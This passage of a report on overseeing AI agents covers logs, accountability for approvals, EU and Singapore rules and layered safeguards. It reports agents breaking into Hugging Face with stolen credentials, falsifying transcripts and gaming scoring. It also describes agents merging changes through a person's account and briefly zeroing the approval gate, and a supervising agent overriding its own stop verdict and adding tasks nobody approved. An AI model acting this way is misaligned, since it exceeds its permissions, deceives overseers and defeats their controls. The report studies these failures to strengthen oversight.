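Searches for specific behaviour were also unreliable. The 7% figure comes from an AI search that flagged 96 transcripts, but it missed several that the researchers knew were falsified, so the true share is probably higher. Results depended on how the researchers phrased the question. At least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts under a strict definition, while looser definitions that included other tampering with the scoring gave about 50%.

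The AI's summaries could be misleading even when the facts were right. METR found that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, so METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misrepresented some of the evidence, though the researchers noticed no such case. Using a different model for at least part of the analysis would reduce that risk.

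Despite these errors, the researchers could not have finished the investigation in six days without AI. The sensible approach is to use AI to find passages and have people read the originals before drawing an important conclusion. The researchers tried to do this, but the passages were often hard to understand without much context, and they had to accept much of the AI's work without fully checking it.

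They also couldn't rerun the main model to test what had caused its behaviour, because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

### Reading a log in time to act

A log doesn't prevent harm if people read it only afterward. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the break-in had ended. It linked this activity to Hugging Face on July 20. By then, Hugging Face had already announced that someone had broken into its systems.

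OpenAI could have acted on earlier records. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an internal service as a message board. The staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the service had failed, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the service offline and added restrictions, but resumed the security tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about the message board or its significance.

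Axios concluded from the report that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The June alarm is the most instructive, because the evidence was recorded and people saw it, understood part of it and let the test continue.

OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' actions and reasoning. Severe alerts now go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own judgement about a case it already understood. The pause rule may matter as much as the monitoring, since it would have made it harder to let the June test continue on an uncertain judgement.

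Kainan and Hershman's gate also reads logs before the work is finished and could stop faulty code from going into use. But it couldn't undo something the agent had already done during the session, such as sending a password to an outside server.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Much of METR's account of the agents' motives comes from the agents' written reasoning. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but wrote that they wanted to help the others. They also wrote openly about deceiving the scoring system, and METR saw no sign that they wanted to falsify the reasoning itself. This makes the reasoning more credible, because an agent trying to hide its motives would be unlikely to write this down.

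A model's stated reason for an action can be plausible yet have little to do with what caused the action. The Replit agent's claim that it "panicked" may be an example. Some analysis tools also fill in missing reasoning by guessing it from the agent's inputs and outputs. A log should therefore mark recorded reasoning as the agent's own account and label any reconstruction separately. Investigators can use reasoning to decide where to look, then rely on tool calls and outside records to establish what happened.

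### Privacy and security

A full log contains a copy of whatever the agent reads. For the Lisbon trip, that could include Reis's home address, card details and movements. For a coding agent, it could include passwords and customer records.

One response is the system that *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes for scientists who run agents on shared computers. It ties each agent's actions to a user's identity and records how much each person uses the system, but stores the content of their exchanges only with consent. Without that content, operators can trace a job to a user but may not be able to tell whether the user asked for it or the agent misunderstood.

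Logs can also attract attackers. In the July incident, the agents searched Hugging Face partly hoping to find records of other test runs, which might have revealed how the scoring worked. A company should limit who can read its logs and remove passwords from them before storage. If it removes passwords after signing, the hash changes and the log no longer matches the signed statement.

Deleting old logs reduces both risks, although the law may require a company to keep some of them for a time. Under Kainan and Hershman's design, the signed statement would still list the people, tools and times involved, but nobody could check the details any longer. Wang and colleagues suggest finding the smallest set of records that a given purpose needs by withholding one type of record at a time and checking whether the analysis still works. In the Lisbon example, deleting the text of the receipts would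 protect Reis's privacy but remove the one line that explains the refund error.

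## Who is accountable for an approved action

The log of the Lisbon claims shows that Ana Reis approved the refund as an expense two seconds after the request appeared. Whether she should answer for the mistake is a separate question. It is reasonable to hold a person accountable for an approved action only if three conditions hold:

1. Someone can trace the action to that person's decision.
2. The person had a duty to stop the action if it was wrong, and the power to do so.
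3. The person had a fair chance to judge it.

Some proposals for governing agents deal mainly with tracing responsibility after an action. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) would have companies record each approval, override and reason for a decision. Kainan and Hershman's signed statements must name an accountable owner but need not name a human reviewer. In their worked example, the owner and the reviewer are the same person, so the record doesn't show that anyone else looked at the work.

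Reis's case meets the first two conditions, because the log links her to the approval and she could have refused. The third is doubtful, because the request didn't mention a refund. She could have opened the slip, but nothing in the request suggested that she needed to.

### The hundredth request of the day

To have a fair chance of judging a proposal well, a reviewer needs accurate information, enough time and knowledge, a manageable workload, and the freedom to refuse without being punished for slowing things down. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a reviewer who handled 300 of an agent's proposals a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each, and the reviewer reaches the hundredth after more than two and a half hours of continuous work.

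In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of the dangerous commands. If reviewers at work behaved similarly, about 19 in 20 would approve a dangerous command if it were their hundredth request, so an employer could hardly blame the approval on one person's unusual carelessness.

A reviewer's responsibility for a mistaken approval depends on whether they could have done better with reasonable effort. The fact that many reviewers make the same mistake doesn't by itself excuse it. Many drivers speed, but they remain responsible for the accidents they cause because they could have slowed down. Similarly, a reviewer who sets their own pace and clicks through 100 requests to finish early had a fair chance to catch the mistake and didn't take it. A reviewer whose employer demands 300 decisions a day may have had no such chance, and the manager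 who set the quota was in a better position to prevent the mistake. The book also treats the overloaded reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight was badly designed. It would fix the problem earlier, at the point where the agent based its plan on something it had only inferred.

Safety measures can also make the second condition harder to meet. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes this as a dilemma. Software that restricts what an overseer can do may prevent accidents, but it also weakens the link between the overseer's choices and the outcome. In extreme cases, the overseer becomes a scapegoat for a system they barely control. Such restrictions can still be worth keeping, but whoever sets them should take on some of the responsibility.

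### When an agent uses a person's account

Approval records can fail to show who is accountable even when every approval carries a name. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London start-up that builds software for analysing loans. Manji, the technical lead, managed two engineers, and all three used coding agents. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of how a firm protects its clients' data. As evidence of control, it planned to show that an account other than the author's had approved every change to its main code.

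Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team and its agents merged 263 changes into the main code, not counting routine updates by a bot. All 263 had the necessary approval and had passed the required test. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Of these 71 changes, 57 also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on them. GitHub recorded all 71 approvals as ordinary approvals by Manji.

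Manji made some of the decisions on those 71 changes and had an agent pass them on, but left others to agents told to review the code critically. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now establish who decided each one. People may not have read the other 192 changes closely. One engineer reported that agents read the code and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked the agents' findings and made the decision.

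The approval record also lost information that people had given. Just after the study period, one engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two unconditional approvals, and both changes went through without the fix.

Because the agents used Manji's account, they could also change the approval gate. On 29 September, before the company enforced the rule consistently, an agent's script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one change and restored the setting ten seconds later. In August, an agent told only to research and report had merged two changes.

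Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only approvals from people, and letting only people control the gate's settings. The record of who decided should come through a channel the agent can't use, because otherwise an agent could write "approved by Manji" itself. Three days after the study period, the company had not yet made these changes.

The case covers three people and two weeks of full enforcement, so the 27% is weak evidence about other companies. It does show that a company can have a complete set of named approvals and still not know who made the decisions. Even when the named person did make the decision, the harness can carry out something other than what they approved. Abdo and Brom cite a taxonomy of six ways this can happen.

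### The moral crumple zone

People may blame the person nearest to a failure without asking how much control that person had. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails, and this protects the system's reputation.

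One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open and was draining the cooling water, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. No instrument showed the water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks that the plant's filters were clogged but kept the reactor running. Early news reports nevertheless blamed the accident mainly on human error.

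Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them drew attention away from the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped what the operators could see and do.

An approval gate makes this kind of blame easy, because it records one person's name just before the harm occurs. In the Lisbon case, that person is Reis, although other people designed a request that left out the word "refund". But a reviewer who ignores a clear and accurate warning shares the blame, even if the system has other faults.

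### Whether oversight requirements can legitimise bad systems

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that requiring a human reviewer can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on governments' use of algorithms and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for errors to front-line staff.

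Green cites European data protection law as one example of how much can depend on a reviewer's presence. The law restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", so adding a person may take a decision outside the restriction, even if that person approves everything and changes no decisions. A regulator could refuse to count a token review, but would need evidence of how the reviewer worked.

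The experiments on agents support Green's first point. Green's second point depends on what would have happened without the requirement. If an agency would have used the algorithm anyway, even a weak reviewer may prevent some harm. If the agency got permission only because it promised a reviewer, the requirement may have caused more harm than it prevented. Green's evidence predates current agents and mostly concerns algorithms that advise officials, but Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment of a specific decision, which closely matches an approval gate.

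Green would require a government agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Green doesn't want governments to leave decisions to algorithms without human review. For an agent, the evidence requirement would mean testing the reviewers before relying on them.

Naming an approver still has some value, because people tend to take more care when they know they may have to explain a decision, and someone harmed by it needs a person to appeal to. But these benefits don't justify blaming an overloaded reviewer. The threat of blame can't supply missing information or make 300 careful decisions a day possible, and it may lead reviewers to refuse harmless requests. An appeal should also go to someone other than the original approver, who would otherwise be judging their own decision. The benefits are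 therefore better reasons to name a senior owner who can change the workload, the request screen or the agent's permissions.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act has rules relevant to all three conditions, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, which helps people trace what happened.

Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. This is a modest goal, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still be too tired to resist it by the hundredth request.

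Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. "Support" could reasonably include a manageable workload, but the article does not limit the number of decisions.

The Act has no separate category for agents, so an agent's risk level depends on how an organisation uses it. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas, along with AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that files expenses or writes ordinary software normally would not. These three articles would therefore not cover most of the approval prompts discussed so far.

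None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in the listed areas, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October, the rules will now apply to those systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay is partly due to missing technical standards. By October, only the standard on quality management had appeared, so companies still had no official standard for effective oversight.

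Even when the duties apply, assigning a reviewer doesn't transfer the organisation's responsibility to that person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes oversight, a control the organisation must have, from accountability for personal data, which stays with the organisation under European and Indian law. The book adds that no court has yet decided how to divide responsibility between the party an agent acts for and the person who reviews its actions.

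### Singapore's guidance and the OWASP requirement

Singapore's 2026 framework is written specifically for agents and isn't limited to high-risk uses. It is voluntary, whereas the AI Act allows regulators to impose fines. But the framework's advice is more practical, since IMDA asks organisations to train reviewers and audit their approvals.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security standards for software, has a narrower requirement that developers log the approver's identity, the action's parameters and the decision. AWS also asks for the time and the reviewer's reasons in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*. Written reasons can reveal what the reviewer considered, although a reviewer could meet the requirement by writing only "looks fine". A log with all these fields would still have listed Manji as the approver of the 71 changes unless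 the company had also separated the agents' accounts from Manji's.

### How an organisation can show that its review is real

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes judging human review by how reviewers behave. Its draft framework has banks describe how independently each agent works, where it operates, what it may do and what controls contain it. A bank can claim that people approve every important action only if its records show that reviewers take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the records show that reviewers consistently approve actions reflexively, the framework classes the agent as more autonomous, regardless of its settings.

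The table lists three kinds of evidence that Hsu and colleagues suggest. It also includes a second review of sampled decisions, which is one way to carry out the audits that IMDA recommends.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time per approval | Some approvals were too fast for anyone to have read the request | Whether a slow reviewer was reading |
| Edit and rejection rates | The reviewer sometimes changes or stops an action | Whether the reviewer stops the right ones |
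| Second review of a random sample | How often reviewers approve common errors | Rare errors, or those that both reviewers miss |
| Harmless test requests that should be refused | How often reviewers catch known errors | Whether they would catch a different kind of error |

Like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, edit and rejection rates prove little by themselves. A second review gives better evidence, particularly if the second person has more time and doesn't know the original decision. But it can easily miss rare errors. Suppose a reviewer approved 1,000 requests, of which 5 were dangerous, and a colleague rechecks a random tenth of them. The chance that the sample contains even one of the five is only about 41%:

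1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Test requests, which work like the canaries described earlier, avoid this problem. In the method Hsu and colleagues describe, the harness intercepts each test action, so approving it does no harm. Even a perfect score needs careful interpretation, though. A reviewer who misses 14% of such requests would still have about a 5% chance of refusing all 20 in a test:

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

The reviewer would need to refuse about 59 test requests in a row to rule out a miss rate above 5% with the same confidence. At one per working day, that would take almost three months, and the reviewer's attention might change in that time. Pooling several reviewers' results could give an answer sooner, but the average could hide a reviewer who approves everything.

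These measures work only if the organisation knows who is reviewing. At Bashi AI, a test request sent to Manji's account might have measured an agent's ability to spot errors instead of Manji's. The agent could have reviewed slowly, rejected some changes and passed every test without a person seeing any of the requests.

Who does the measuring also matters. Hsu and colleagues distinguish between claims that a bank states, claims it has tested itself and claims that an independent assessor has tested. Independence is important because the results can shift responsibility onto the bank. If a bank learns that its reviewers catch only 5% of test requests and leaves their workload unchanged, it can't fairly blame the next reviewer who misses a real one. A bank can avoid learning this by never running the test, so clients and regulators have good reason to insist on the test.

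## How the safeguards work when combined

Each safeguard leaves a gap that another can fill. Success criteria define what the plan should achieve. People can compare the log with the approved plan and use it to check the agent's report. The report shows reviewers the few points that need a decision. But if every safeguard relies on the same information, they can all miss the same mistake.

### One task from start to finish

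Suppose Ana Reis uses the whole sequence of safeguards for her Lisbon receipts. She writes the four criteria and the scope declaration from the earlier example, and the harness enforces the scope. The agent then proposes a plan, which states the assumption that every slip records money spent. Reis approves it, forgetting that the hotel gave her a refund.

The agent drafts 30 claims and enters the €60 refund as an expense. Software then tests the drafts against the criteria, and they pass because every receipt appears once and the total equals the sum of the claims.

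The criteria, the plan approval and the tests have now missed the refund. But because the plan stated the assumption, the report has to list it, marked as unchecked and linked to the logged text of the slips. Reis follows the link and finds the word "refund" on slip 18. The harness holds every submission until she answers, so no money has gone out. She refuses, adds a criterion about refunds, and has the agent correct the drafts. The company can then search the logs of earlier trips for the same mistake.

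The order matters because if the harness had submitted each claim as soon as the agent drafted it, the error would have appeared in the same report only after the payments had started. Reis could also have skimmed the report, as many people skim plans, but she needed only one of the several chances the sequence gave her to catch the error.

### Nine pieces of work under one workflow

Abdo and Brom studied a similar sequence in real use by running their workflow in Claude Code on nine pieces of work, which they call features, across seven projects. The work included a numerical solver, a video-analysis program, two book revisions and the paper reporting the study. By the end, the agents had completed five features and 288 of the 581 planned tasks.

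Each feature starts as a record of the main decision, followed by a specification, a plan and a list of tasks. An AI reviewer checks each document against a fixed list of defects, and a person must approve the document before the next stage starts. A supervising agent then gives each task to a separate working agent, along with a list of the files that agent may change. After each block of tasks, the supervising agent compares the project folder with an inventory taken at the start of the round. It is instructed to stop if it finds a change that wasn't declared in any task.

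The AI reviewer seemed useful. In the four projects with surviving reports, its first review reported at least one blocking defect in 15 of 20 documents, including every specification and every task list. Common examples were technical claims without a source, criteria that depended on taste, and tests that nobody could run as written. Defects like these weaken every later safeguard, because nobody can check a result against a vague criterion. But nobody confirmed that the reported defects were real. The reviewer gave a clean report only 5 times in 111, although its instructions described that as the usual result, so it may have been too critical.

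The supervising agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 file checks, and the check stopped the work in only four of those cases.

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks | Work stopped by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-sync software | 6 | 3 |
| Supervising agent, mostly at the authors' request | 3 | 0 |
| Test command that rebuilt files | 1 | 0 |
| Working agent | 1 | 1 |

Most of these changes were harmless, and the working agents largely kept to their lists of files. The count is incomplete because the supervising agent marked some other undeclared changes as clean.

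### Why the supervising agent was the weak point

The supervising agent ran the check, recorded the result and decided whether the result required it to stop. When it had to judge whether a rule applied, it usually decided to continue. In one case it logged a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original verdict remained, but the work continued. At least three times, the agent took a new inventory after an undeclared change, which made the change part of the baseline for later checks.

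The supervising agent also weakened the other safeguards. During a book revision, it asked the authors whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them with openly licensed ones. It took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. The AI reviewer told the supervising agent that nobody had approved the tasks, but the agent edited them and sent them out within two minutes without asking. The authors later ordered it to restore the old figures.

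The supervising agent also influenced what the AI reviewer read. In 39 of 81 recorded review requests, it added its own text, such as claims that it had fixed earlier defects. A reviewer who receives such a claim may look less closely at the place where the defect was.

People contributed to the failures too. The authors asked for changes in the middle of a round, and the workflow had no way to approve and declare them. The self-driving laboratory had the same gap when its researcher raised the injection limit outside the approval step. Logging a problem also didn't ensure that anyone dealt with it. A working agent noted in four tasks that a chapter never referred to two of its figures, but nobody acted until the authors read the chapter.

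The study has serious limits. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow, ran every project and were its only users. They had no comparison group, so they can't say whether the file lists kept the working agents in scope or the agents would have stayed there anyway. Claude Code also did the analysis, using logs it had written. The bias in those logs probably favours the supervising agent, since it kept the record of its own checks. That makes the failures it recorded more convincing than the clean results.

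### Instructions, structure and enforced controls

In *Introducing Consort*, Hartman (2026) distinguishes enforced controls from two other ways to make a coding agent follow rules. One is persuasion, which means giving the model instructions that it may ignore. The other is front-loaded structure, in which people start with a careful specification and plan, then largely trust the agent to follow them.

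For the receipts, persuasion would be an instruction never to change earlier claims, structure would be an approved plan that includes only new claims, and an enforced control would be an account without permission to edit old ones. Abdo and Brom's workflow had gates and documents at every stage, but it relied almost entirely on persuasion because the agents themselves carried out the rules.

In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) compared instructions with enforced limits. Their agents translated a large physics program from Fortran, an older programming language, into C++. In each run, one agent wrote code and another reviewed it, for up to five cycles. The researchers enforced the limits in software in their own harness, CodeScribe, but stated them only in the prompt in Claude Code.

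Agents in Claude Code often exceeded their step limit, and one took 67 steps against a limit of 30. None exceeded it in CodeScribe, as expected of a working software limit, but the overruns in Claude Code show that the software limit was needed. With the Opus 5 model, CodeScribe cost $0.95 to $1.07 per translated file, compared with $1.18 and $1.88 in Claude Code. With Sonnet 5, however, CodeScribe cost more, at about $2 per file compared with $1.12 in Claude Code, partly because the model kept making requests that CodeScribe rejected. The cost comparison is rough because there were only three runs of the Claude Code loop.

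Dhruv and colleagues also did not let agents start a new group of files while three finished groups were waiting for human approval. A rule like this slows the agents down when reviewers fall behind, instead of letting a backlog build up that people will approve in a hurry.

Abdo and Brom suggest moving their file check into software that saves each inventory and imposes a stop the agent cannot override. They haven't tested this. The sync software caused more than half of the recorded alarms, and if every harmless sync change stopped the work, people would soon learn to dismiss the stops. The checking software would therefore first need to recognise such changes.

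Hartman's own system, Consort, enforces its rules throughout. Software determines the order of the steps, people approve each decision, and agents cannot weaken the tests for the task they are working on. Hartman has planned an experiment on whether this produces better code but has not yet run it. Enforcement can't correct a bad rule. In the translation project, the specification didn't explain how to translate a file that defines four levels of numerical precision. Some agents used real C++ number types and others used plain integers as placeholders. Both versions passed every test because the translated code never used those definitions.

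### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose that a human review misses 60% of errors and an automatic check misses 40%. The share that gets past both depends on how often the check fails on the errors that the review has already missed:

*share both miss = share the review misses × share of those that the check also misses*

If the failures are independent, the check misses 40% of whatever the review missed:

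0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Of 100 errors, 24 get through. But if the two fail on the same cases, all 40 errors that the check misses are among the 60 that the review misses:

0.6 × (40 / 60) = 0.40

Now 40 errors get through, as many as with the check alone, so the review has added nothing. Each safeguard's miss rate is the same in both cases, so measuring them separately can't show how well they work together.

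In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers and the AI classifier often missed the same ones. The testers refused 6 of the commands that the classifier missed, but would have refused about 16 if the failures had been independent. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise as dangerous.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured the second factor in the formula directly. They gave Claude models code changes that had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 of the changes failed stricter ones. Even the best model and setting accepted 45% of those 55. The AI reviewer was therefore useful after the tests, but far from sufficient. The miss rate may be overstated, because for 32 of the 55 changes the original request may not have required what the stricter tests checked.

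### What makes failures coincide

Safeguards often fail together because they rely on the agent's own account. Suppose the agent transcribes the refund slip as "hotel, €60" and drops the word "refund". If the arithmetic check, the AI reviewer and Reis all work from that transcription rather than the slip itself, they will all accept the claim.

The remedy is to base each check on a source that the agent didn't write. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to agents that operate scientific instruments. An agent's plan, its memory of an approval or its statement that it has finished must never replace the actual record. In the self-driving laboratory, Liu and colleagues placed checks both in the agent's software and in a separate service beside the instrument. The agent's software stopped nine of the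 12 refused or deferred requests. The separate service stopped the other three, two because another session was using the instrument and one because its queue was full.

Combined checks can also all miss the same error if the criteria they share leave out a rule. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without an outside specification can only compare the code with itself. One experiment used a function that calculates an aircraft's reserve fuel, with the required times for jet and piston aircraft swapped. A Claude model declared the swapped values correct in all five attempts. Gemini caught the mistake every time, but none of the four models tested caught an error involving a rule for medical codes. Tests written from the actual rules caught every error. The comparison favored the tests because their author knew where the errors were, but a reviewer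 who doesn't know a rule still can't notice that the code breaks it.

Using a different model for review helps somewhat. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. A fresh review by the same model found 56 errors, and a review by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, which is more than the 64 found by two reviews from the Claude model but fewer than the 96 or so that independent reviews with the same success rates would have found. The mixed pair may have done better partly because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews found almost as many errors.

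Better models may make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of two models judging the same claims, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. An organisation that upgrades both its agent and its AI reviewer may therefore get fewer errors, but the reviewer could miss a larger share of those that remain.

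Organisations can measure how much their safeguards overlap by planting errors and recording which ones each safeguard catches. If a second reviewer finds only errors that the first found, replacing the second review with a different kind of check will probably help more than adding a third reviewer.

### What the extra layers cost

An AI review is often cheap, but repeated reviews add up. Shen and colleagues paid $23.30 for 270 reviews by Opus 5.5, or about 9 cents each. In three of Abdo and Brom's projects, reviews beyond the one the workflow required used about 75% of the AI reviewer's tokens. Thirty of these extra reviews followed a report that listed no blocking defect, and six of those 30 found one in the revised document. Abdo and Brom suggest showing users the cost and letting them decide whether to review again.

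Extra agents can also add cost without improving the result. Dhruv and colleagues found that a simple loop of one writer and one reviewer translated about as many files as a team of agents working in parallel, at roughly a third of the cost per file. Each agent in the team had to read the same background material before starting.

People's time is usually the scarcer resource. The more detailed plans and the best approval screen described earlier at least doubled the time people spent on each review. Extra documents can therefore make people less careful unless someone removes other requests. The documents are also useful for more than safety, since Abdo and Brom's agents could use the task lists and logs to resume interrupted work.

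A rough calculation shows when another human check is worthwhile. Suppose that 5% of trips still contain an error after all the existing checks, that a colleague would catch half of those errors, and that a typical error costs €120. The colleague's check then saves an average of €3 per trip:

0.05 × 0.5 × €120 = €3

If the check takes 15 minutes of paid time, it costs more than it saves. For an agent that pays suppliers, where a typical error might cost €20,000, the same check would save an average of €500 each time. But if the colleague reads the same misleading screen as Reis and misses the same errors, the check saves nothing in either case.

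Hartman considers a lighter system reasonable for a throwaway prototype, and strict enforcement worthwhile for code that handles money or personal data. For reversible work of little value, an enforced limit on access, an automatic log and a look at the finished result may be enough. The limit and the log take some effort to set up but need little attention afterwards. A written plan and a separate approval are worth adding when the agent will take an irreversible action, or when an early mistake would spoil much of the later work. Even a small task needs both if its last step sends a payment or publishes a private file.
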